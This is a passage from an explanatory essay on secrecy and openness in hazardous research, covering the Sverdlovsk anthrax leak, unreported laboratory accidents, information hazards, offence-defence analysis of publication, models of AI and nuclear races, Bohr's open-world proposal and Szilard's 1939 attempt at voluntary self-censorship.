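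The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that information is worth more to people who already have power, so general openness would help them most. Brin replies that secrets are also worth more to the powerful. He thinks free societies cope with unequal power by setting strong groups against each other, such as unions against managers and regulators against tycoons. Campaign groups let ordinary citizens join in. This is a good answer where such groups exist and can act on what they learn.

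Sometimes other scientists learn of an error and it survives anyway. Dhawan and colleagues recount that the Swedish researcher Sven Gard presented findings that Jonas Salk's method of inactivating the polio virus was ineffective. Salk did not make the changes critics proposed, and a large trial of his vaccine began in 1954. American regulators could not check every dose and relied on the manufacturers. In April 1955, vaccine from Cutter Laboratories that still contained live virus caused 164 cases of severe paralysis and ten deaths. This was a cherished error in Kantrowitz's sense, and other scientists knew about it. Secrecy became a factor later, when the health authorities never saw a report on Wyeth's vaccine.

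### How the anthrax got out at Sverdlovsk

The anthrax leak of 1979 is the only well-documented accident in an illegal biological weapons programme. It came from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. According to Dhawan and colleagues, workers there had complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance checks. In early April somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) attributes this to a miscommunication about the filter.

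The story about contaminated meat was false but fairly plausible, because animals in the region had carried anthrax since before the revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city were dying of it that April. The first published report with the correct place and time appeared in January 1980, in a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. Meselson notes in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the report's source was anonymous and that it blamed an explosion at a military site. American intelligence analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit by the Soviet defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

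In 1988 two Soviet doctors travelled to the United States and described 96 cases of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 64 of them fatal. They said 79 people had caught it from eating meat and 17 through the skin. The biologist Matthew Meselson and three of his later co-authors heard them and thought the account was plausible but needed more evidence. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explain how they gathered that evidence on visits to the city in 1992 and 1993, which became possible after the Soviet Union collapsed.

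Without the hospital records, the team had to identify the victims from other sources. The Russian government had a list of 68 people who died, compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team also read the gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, and used pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

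The interviewers asked where each person had been before falling ill. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Nine patients had neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city, but five of them had attended classes for military reservists that began on Monday 2 April at the army base next to Compound 19.

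Investigators used airport weather records to date the release to 2 April, when the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of the day. It seldom did so again that month. Six villages where livestock died of anthrax lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not have made people and sheep ill in a straight line downwind of a military laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues cite genetic studies that put the release a day or two later, but this does not change the conclusion about where it came from.

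Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, and thought that the government's list probably included most or all of the dead. Manheim and Lewis put the deaths above 100, as the witnesses did, and cite a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme. If the lower figure is right, the number of deaths that the Soviet doctors gave in 1988 was nearly correct, though the cause they gave was wrong. Meselson and colleagues did not know what had caused the release or what work the laboratory had been doing. The account of the filter comes from other sources.

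### What the false story changed

A district commission led the city's response to the outbreak at first, and around 10 April a regional one that included the Soviet deputy minister of health replaced it. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and from the next day most patients suspected of having it went to a single hospital. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave antibiotics to everyone in the household. In mid-April clinics began offering vaccination to 59,000 people in the worst-affected district, and about 80% of them had at least one dose.

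The story about meat also led to other measures. Officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city, posters warned people not to touch sick animals, and police shot stray dogs. The military, who were best placed to say what had happened, took little or no part in the medical effort.

Going by the dates of death Meselson and colleagues list, at least 21 of the 66 had died by the end of 11 April, the day of the laboratory confirmation. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics taken before symptoms begin can prevent inhaled anthrax. A warning on the day of the leak would therefore have given doctors about a week to treat most of the people at risk. Doctors would also have known to treat people who had been downwind. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so a patient's family needed antibiotics mainly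 if they had been downwind too. The ceramics factory in the strip had about 1,500 daytime workers, and 18 of the documented patients worked there.

Nobody has established when the officers at Compound 19 understood what had happened, and the number of lives a prompt warning would have saved depends on that. Officials at the site told Russian newspapers in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape, but Dhawan and colleagues report that senior officers learned of the accident.

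The false story also protected the weapons programme from blame, so it was useful to the people who told it long after it could make any difference to the patients. Hoffman (2010) published internal documents from the last years of the Cold War in which the top Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the programme.

None of this caused the leak, but secrecy may have contributed to it in two other ways. The workers' complaints about filters went only to people inside the programme, and an independent inspector with the power to stop the machines might have acted on them. The Soviet Union had also signed a treaty banning such weapons, so it could hardly have run the programme without hiding it. The second point is stronger, but it applies to illegal programmes and has little bearing on a lawful laboratory that keeps some of its results confidential.

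### The same faults in the open

The missing filter at Compound 19 was a known fault that went unrepaired, an ordinary maintenance failure that also happens at laboratories everybody knows about. Pirbright, in the south of England, was the only site in the United Kingdom allowed to keep the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle, sheep and pigs. In 2007 the virus leaked from a damaged waste pipe between a vaccine factory and a research institute on the site. The drains had long been in bad condition, and Dhawan and colleagues report that the damage was known but nobody dealt with it until the disease appeared on nearby farms. The outbreak infected 278 animals, led to the slaughter of 1,578 and cost an estimated £200 million.

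The aftermath was very different, and nobody had to wait thirteen years for the government to name the source. Countries have to report such a disease to the World Organisation for Animal Health within 24 hours of confirming it, and they risk trade bans if they delay. Dhawan and colleagues found little misinformation about the Pirbright leak. The response still had failures. Investigators missed an infected farm, officials declared the outbreak over too early, and the disease came back in September.

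The best evidence that concealment can help cause an accident comes from the Institute of Virology in Beijing. In February 2004 two students there caught SARS, a dangerous lung disease. Official reports suggest that one of them had failed to inactivate a sample properly and contaminated a microscope room, where the other picked up the virus. Both went to hospital and recovered. In March another student fell ill, although she did not work with the virus. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. A fourth researcher at the institute caught the disease in April.

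A joint report by the World Health Organization and China in April 2004 left out the two February cases, and Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute had not disclosed them. If the health authorities had heard about them at once, they could have examined how the institute was inactivating its samples before the third student became ill. The warning was not passed on, and a worse accident followed. But the people who needed it were health officials and the building's other staff, so publishing it in a newspaper would have helped only if there had been no other way to reach them.

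*Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American system, lists among the drawbacks of classification the wrong decisions people make because relevant facts are kept from them. Its example is the 1960 presidential election, when the challenger campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that voters could not check. That was a political mistake rather than an accident, but a safety official without the right clearance could be just as unable to check a claim.

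### Why nobody can count the accidents

A handful of cases cannot settle whether secret laboratories have more accidents than open ones. That would require comparing accident rates, and the data on those rates are very poor.

Manheim and Lewis tried to list every publicly known event between 1975 and 2016 in which people exposed humans or animals to a pathogen that could serve as a weapon, or to one that needs similar safeguards. They included deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but left out infections that health workers caught from patients. They searched news stories, books, government reports and journals, though not systematically, and found 71 events. Most were laboratory accidents in the United States.

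They call their list a lower bound at best, because people have good reasons not to report accidents. A worker who reports one may be blamed for it even after taking every precaution, the laboratory may lose its funding, and the government behind it may be embarrassed. A separate review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71 events. Many of the others became known because a campaign group called the Sunshine Project asked American universities for their records between 2003 and 2006, though only a fraction of the universities answered. The requests are an example of Brin's mutual accountability, and they also show how much the record depends on someone asking for it.

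An anonymous survey in Belgium gives some idea of how many laboratory infections never become public. Only three were publicly known there, but when researchers promised staff anonymity and asked about the years 2007 to 2012, they learned of between 74 and 95 more, including 19 to 26 with more dangerous pathogens such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Belgium had no secret weapons programme, but embarrassment and the lack of any reason to publish were enough to hide most of the infections.

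Canada requires laboratories that handle human pathogens to report accidents to the national health agency. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, followed the 1,058 people involved up to 2024, of whom 36 developed an infection. Manheim and Lewis list only one Canadian event among their 71. The two figures can't be compared as rates, because their list stops in 2016 and covers only the most dangerous pathogens, while more than half of the affected Canadians worked in hospitals. But mandatory reporting at least lets a country count how many people its laboratories expose each year.

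Reporting also has limits, because people cannot report a mistake they never noticed. For 11 of the 36 infected Canadians, nobody could say how the pathogen had reached them. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back in 1977 and infected millions of people. Scientists now generally think that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and Manheim and Lewis point out that the laboratory's staff may not have known they had released it. Courtesy had some of the same effect as secrecy in this case. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, and according to Dhawan and colleagues, Western scientists avoided the subject because they wanted to keep working with them during the Cold War.

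Accidents in secret programmes are the hardest to count. Manheim and Lewis list only two in biological weapons programmes after 1975, the Sverdlovsk leak and an alleged accident in Russia in 1999. If that list were complete, weapons laboratories would be far safer than universities, which is very hard to believe. The American weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. Three workers died, and the army revealed the deaths only under pressure from Congress, towards the end of the Vietnam War. The non-fatal infections became public in 2004, when researchers published a review of medical records that are still closed. The case shows that a government can keep hundreds of infections secret for decades. It doesn't show that secrecy made the laboratories more dangerous, because much of the work took place before modern safety equipment and vaccines.

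The accidents that become famous are also a biased sample. In 2004 three laboratory workers at Boston University caught tularaemia, a bacterial disease, from what they had thought was a harmless strain. The university reported the infections late, which was illegal, and the delay became a scandal. Manheim and Lewis think hardly anyone would have noticed if it had reported them on time. A failed cover-up therefore makes an accident much better known, while a successful one keeps it hidden. People who learn about laboratory accidents from the news will often read or hear about concealment, whether or not it makes accidents more common.

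More careful work has the same problem. Dhawan and colleagues found 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024 that led to outbreaks, and chose seven to study closely because other researchers had already analysed them thoroughly. They list late official action, false information and earlier safety problems among the recurring signs of a laboratory outbreak. But they did not examine natural outbreaks in the same way, and governments are often slow and evasive about those too.

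Secret successes are missing from the public record as well. A laboratory that handles dangerous germs in secret for thirty years without an accident leaves no trace there, and neither does one that has many accidents and hides them all. Governments have chosen what to reveal, and they have more reason to celebrate a wartime bomb project that worked than to publish the history of a secret programme that wasted its money. These gaps weaken Kantrowitz's case, because he cannot point to the failures he expects to find. They equally weaken the reply that secret agencies have lasted for decades without an obvious decline, since the agencies control most of the evidence of their performance.

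Nobody has published a fair comparison of secret and open laboratories, which would need the number of infections per worker in both, counted by the same rules. An inspector with access to both could collect those numbers without publishing anything about the research. Similarly, Canadian laboratories already report to their health agency, and some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents.

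## When withholding knowledge lowers the risk: misuse and races

A method for making a germ deadlier or breaking a widely used code, unlike news of a laboratory accident, may be most useful to a reader who means harm. Withholding such a method can lower the risk, but only if few other people could find it and somebody can build a defence before they find it. Governments and companies also keep secrets from their rivals in races for powerful technology, but it is much less clear whether this secrecy makes them more or less careful.

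### What a misuser can learn

Three of the hazards in Bostrom's typology describe how a publication could help someone do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ or the blueprint of a bomb. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible has a similar effect, since other people then know that their own attempts can succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to something that is already public. An attacker has to work out which of countless ways to do harm is most likely to succeed, and experts who discuss the attack they fear most help him choose.

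People who withhold one kind of information often reveal another. The botulinum researchers withheld the data but disclosed that the toxin existed. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their methods secret, but with their statement on cryptography they alerted code-breakers that there was something to find. The statement was an idea hazard, but the companies had a good reason to publish it, because the owners of vulnerable systems need to know that they should switch to newer standards.

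Publicity has prompted biological weapons programmes even when it revealed no technique. Lewis and colleagues recount that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began its programme after Americans had voiced concern about bioterrorism. A summary of writing on information hazards, published by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start new projects, gives a more everyday example. Anyone could have poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol for years, but people began doing it only after the idea got publicity.

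Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the information. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer. He calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The famous examples are all failures because, according to Nonlinear's summary, nobody hears about successful suppression, so we cannot tell how often suppression backfires.

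### The trouble with a scale from open to secret

Lewis and colleagues think the danger of a fact depends on who learns it and what they would need to use it. They therefore reject the usual framing of these cases as a choice between openness, for faster science, and secrecy, for safety. Even with perfect instructions, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. A biological result might be dangerous if a hostile government learned it but harmless if a terrorist did, because the terrorist lacked the money, equipment or practical skill to apply it.

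Misusers also differ in what they could discover on their own. If the only likely misusers are a few highly skilled people, hiding an easy discovery does little good, because they have probably made it already and publishing it helps everyone else prepare. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky when there are many unskilled misusers, because most of them would never have thought of it. Researchers who defend a publication by saying that any competent expert could have worked it out answer only part of the objection, since most criminals are not competent experts.

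In some cases no single level of secrecy can deal with two threats at once, because openness helps one and secrecy helps the other. Publishing the mutations that could let bird flu spread between people may help a terrorist, but withholding them makes it harder for health officials to recognise the same mutations in wild strains. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case.

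They propose three principles instead: researchers should try to predict, before they begin, which work could produce hazardous information; describe how a result would help good and bad people, and by how much; and disclose it in whatever way puts the bad people at the greatest disadvantage, for example by checking who gets access or by not spelling out how someone could misuse it. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle with missing pieces to judge how much a result adds. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. A piece can also become more dangerous with time, as a published genome does when the cost of building an organism from its sequence falls.

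The principles lead to different decisions in different cases. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result might have helped someone make a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper only endangered people. Some experts thought it had helped by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues think publishing needed a very strong justification, because the worst outcome was a catastrophe for civilisation. The worst outcome for the botulinum toxin was a terror weapon that would be hard to spread widely, so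 the benefit of having other laboratories check the claim probably justified at least limited disclosure.

These principles list factors for researchers to weigh without giving a method for weighing them, and they rely on foresight that researchers may not have. After the mousepox paper, another group at the same institution said that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If researchers at the same institution disagree about what was foreseeable, a funder will often find it hard to judge from a proposal what the work could lead to.

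### Whom a publication helps more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list in more detail what to weigh. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that writes text, fearing that people would use it to write fake news and reviews. Critics objected with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a program anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold in other fields.

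They note that one publication can help both attackers and defenders. It helps an attacker only if he can understand and apply the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it or heard it from other attackers. They therefore place the people who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the result but not to find it. Different parts of a publication help different people. In AI, a new scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Finished code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not have paid for the training.

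Publication also doesn't help defenders who already have the knowledge or cannot use it. Even when it tells them something new, it protects people only if an effective fix exists, someone finds it, and it reaches those at risk at a bearable cost, whereas an attacker needs only one method that works.

Researchers often say that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this, because if everyone reasons that way, nobody holds back. They recommend that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but a researcher acting alone may still face the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone.

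The table below applies their questions to three fields, with some help from Lewis and colleagues on pathogens.

| Question | Software flaws | Pathogen research | AI research as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have found it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some governments might, but most criminals could not | Some governments could copy a published program, but few outsiders would have had the original insight |
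| Can defenders use it? | Yes, a programmer has to know about a flaw to mend it | Sometimes, to watch for dangerous strains or develop drugs | Sometimes, though large technology companies may know already |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, and often within weeks | For some diseases, but not for others | Often not, if the weakness is a useful human habit |
| Does the fix spread quickly? | Often, through automatic updates | Slowly, because somebody has to make a medicine and give it to people | Slowly, because many people have to change what they do |

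The case for publication looks strongest for software flaws, provided the software's maker has had time to write a patch. That case depends more on the patch than on the flaw. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used by hotels and apartment buildings, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the customs of his own field, but locks can't be updated over the internet, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The design of a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, since it helps people make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

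Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from AI in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is far too useful to give up. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls, and attackers could train their own programs to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication worsens security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

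That conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of what laboratories are doing, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing. The factors also have no weights, so two people could go through the list honestly and reach opposite answers.

Later writers disagree about how far the comparison with software holds. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the model to companies that let anyone download their trained AI. It agrees that this favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does, but only tentatively, because many factors affect the balance. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) is more confident that the lessons of computer security carry over. It argues that giving outside researchers access tends to make a product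 more robust, and that neglecting those researchers does not make them go away. The disagreement is partly about different kinds of information. A developer may be able to fix a fault that an outsider reports in an AI system, but nobody can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice in that way.

The entries for software are also out of date. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, set out three conditions for keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has a patch, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the patch must be released before they find it, and users must be able to install the patch before attackers can work out an attack from it. AI now makes it easy for many people to find the same flaw, and the time it takes to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.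 Installing a patch is still slow because it depends on users.

### How long a secret has to last

A simple model can help estimate whether somebody else will find a withheld result before defenders are ready. Suppose other people find it at an average rate of *r* times per year, and defenders need *T* years to prepare. If the discoveries are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance that nobody finds it during those *T* years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from a real case.

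With *r* = 0.5 (one discovery every two years on average) and *T* = 2, the chance that the secret lasts long enough is about 37%. Halving either the time the defenders need or the rate of discovery raises it to 61%, and halving both raises it to about 78%.

A leak does the same damage as a rediscovery, so the rate of leaks adds to *r*. If spies or careless employees would reveal the result once every four years on average, that 78% falls to 61%. People who think about technology races seem to find theft an obvious move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out such a race, and lists the theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in all of them. Games don't measure the real rate, but anyone who relies on secrecy should assume it is above zero.

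The rate is unlikely to stay constant either. If a new tool doubles the rate of discovery in the second year, the 37% drops to 22%. People with the same tool also tend to find the same things at about the same time, so their discoveries are not independent. The formula counts every discoverer as a threat, although many would report the problem to someone who could fix it. An announcement probably increases *r*, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

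The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to estimate *r*. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that a third could too, but without the exact dates outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries were days or months apart.

Secrecy can also lengthen *T* by reducing the number of people who work on a defence, as it did with the botulinum toxin. Suppose defenders need one year if the result is public and two if it is secret, and misusers can act as soon as they learn of it. Publishing then leaves people exposed for a year. With *r* = 0.5, withholding the result leaves them exposed for an average of *T* − (1 − e^(−rT))/*r*, or about nine months, which is slightly better. If secrecy stretches the work to three years, the average exposure rises to about seventeen months, and publishing is better. How much secrecy slows the defenders can therefore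 matter as much as how likely someone else is to find the result.

A researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, but nobody can take back a publication. When estimates of the risk are very uncertain, as they usually are, this also favours withholding the result at first and reconsidering later.

### When rivals know each other's strength

Bostrom points out that secrecy can fail to keep a country ahead in military research, even if the country guards its secrets fairly well. Perhaps no country can hide more than about one generation of weapons. If so, a leader that invents faster only makes its rivals advance faster too, possibly to weapons that make war more destructive for everyone.

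Secrecy between rivals also affects how carefully they work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

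A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". If enmity is 0, a rival's success is also worth 1, so the team does not mind who wins. If enmity is 1, a rival's success is worth 0, the same as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is large, differences in skill usually decide who wins, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

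The researchers worked out what selfish teams would do under three conditions. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all of them choose the same level of safety and have an equal chance of winning. A team that slightly reduces its safety becomes a little more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. If that value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

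If each team knows its own capability but not the others', strong teams can be careful and still expect to win, while weak teams take risks. The winner is the strongest team, so it will be reckless only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when μ is large.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team decides how careful to be based on the size of its lead. It can be careful if the lead is big, but it cuts corners if a rival is close, however strong both teams are. Two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous of the three conditions when μ is large. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the formulas.

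| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but it is hard to arrange because teams usually know something about themselves. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful. Public knowledge is riskier in the top row and safer in the bottom one, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information when hostility is low and skill matters little, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

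The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, which real research seldom guarantees. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, decisiveness measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If decisiveness is 1, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. If it is 50, the same lead wins 99% of the time. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

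Public knowledge makes a race safer when the outcome depends heavily on luck. Two equal states then have little to gain by cutting corners, even if they know they are equal, and a state that learns it is far behind can give up the race instead of gambling to catch up. Private knowledge is better only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little, because equal rivals then become much more dangerous. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with strong enmity, private knowledge became the safer option at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

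They think decisiveness is low when a field is new and rises as the goal gets closer. Early estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists kept publishing important results on fission. They began to conceal their work as the bomb came to look achievable. On this view, openness about capability is safest early in a race and most dangerous near the end. The view also implies that exaggerated talk of rapid, certain progress can do harm by itself, because it persuades rivals that a small lead will be decisive.

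Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 long-range missiles, learned that the Soviets had only four. The "missile gap" that voters had been unable to check a year earlier was in the United States' favor. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a real achievement that everyone could see, and it spurred the United States, a close rival, to launch its own satellite four months later.

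The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases do not test it. The missile race fits the theory only in part. If ignorance had driven the American build-up, one would expect it to have slowed after 1961, yet by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand missiles. Khrushchev's boast was also a lie, so the case is better evidence about false disclosure than about silence.

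### Bohr's open world

Niels Bohr argued for openness. He learned of the American and British bomb project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, and a year later he warned President Roosevelt that any temporary advantage from the bomb might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". In June 1950 he made his case publicly in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950), writing that the fear of being left behind had driven several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. Albert Einstein's later regret supports Bohr's account. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

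Bohr wanted openness to go far beyond the publication of scientific papers, with universal access to information about discoveries and every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, open to international control. He thought control was practical because making the material for a bomb takes a special kind of industrial effort. He wrote that such openness was hardly conceivable without a guarantee of common security in return. He thought the country with the lead should make the offer, since it had the most valuable information to share, and that any government that refused would appear to lack confidence in its own cause.

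Bohr's proposal had a serious weakness in the case of misuse, because universal access to discoveries would have given bomb-making knowledge to countries that lacked it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but not protect their own. But Bohr's argument about suspicion does not require publishing methods. Rivals need to know what the others are building and how far they have got, and an inspectorate could tell them that while keeping the designs confidential.

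Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Bohr mainly because they make different assumptions about how rivals can use information. In their model, the teams choose a level of safety once and cannot make agreements, so all they learn from one another is how close the race is. Bohr expected governments to use information to check whether others were keeping their promises. The model also treats enmity as fixed, whereas Bohr hoped openness would reduce it. If he was right about that, openness could move two rivals from the middle row of the table, where public and private knowledge are equally risky, to the bottom row, where public knowledge is safer.

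A more recent model shows how much it matters whether rivals can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two AI companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. They took up the question after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In the model, disaster becomes possible once the leading company's technology passes a safety threshold, which advances at its own steady pace. The companies care only about profit, but a disaster would end both companies' profits.

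The companies race if the risk of disaster is low, but hold back if it is high because neither wants to lose everything. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, and each company may hold back because the other would start racing in response. When Fudenberg and Koh let the companies hide new systems for a time before release, restraint became harder to sustain, because a company that started racing could build a bigger lead before its rival noticed. Longer delays made racing more tempting. In this model secrecy increases the danger, even though the companies are as selfish as the teams in the 2013 model.

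Countries can also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Bohr had a similar bargain in mind, but in this pact the leader shares only what it can safely give away. Hostility could still undo such arrangements. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and others used a model to show that a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A leader that proves how far ahead it is may therefore provoke a very hostile rival, though it may calm a less hostile one.

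No government adopted Bohr's plan, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented the arms race. The nearest thing to a trial came almost forty years later, when Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's main technical adviser on nuclear arms control, opened parts of the Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who described these events at the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting about Bohr's letter, credits this openness with helping to end the nuclear arms race. However, Gorbachev was already looking for a way out of the race, and a leader who still hoped to win it might never have allowed such scrutiny.

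## When researchers decide alone not to publish

In the spring of 1939 a few refugee physicists in New York asked colleagues in America, Britain, France and Denmark to hold back results that might lead to an atomic bomb. Niels Bohr, who would call for an open world eleven years later, agreed to help. No government had told the refugees to do this, and nobody could punish a physicist who refused. The attempt collapsed within weeks, but a similar one a year later held until after the war.

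### Szilard's first attempt

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, saw the danger before there was much evidence for it. In 1933 he began to wonder whether a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could make an atom release two more neutrons. Each of those could strike another atom, starting a chain reaction that would release enormous energy. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

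Leading British physicists were unimpressed by Szilard. They suspected he wanted money from the patent, and none of the chain reactions he was then considering could have worked. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests they may have been right to see Szilard as "kind of a crank" at the time. Anyone who notices a danger very early will struggle to persuade other people, because the evidence that would convince them does not exist yet.

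In January 1939, Szilard heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, a process called fission. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and prepare for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying fission. In his recollections, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's summary, the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and did not mention secrecy.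 No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing, and their group sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi found the idea repellent but agreed to accept the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper reached New York, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction is possible only if that number is high enough.

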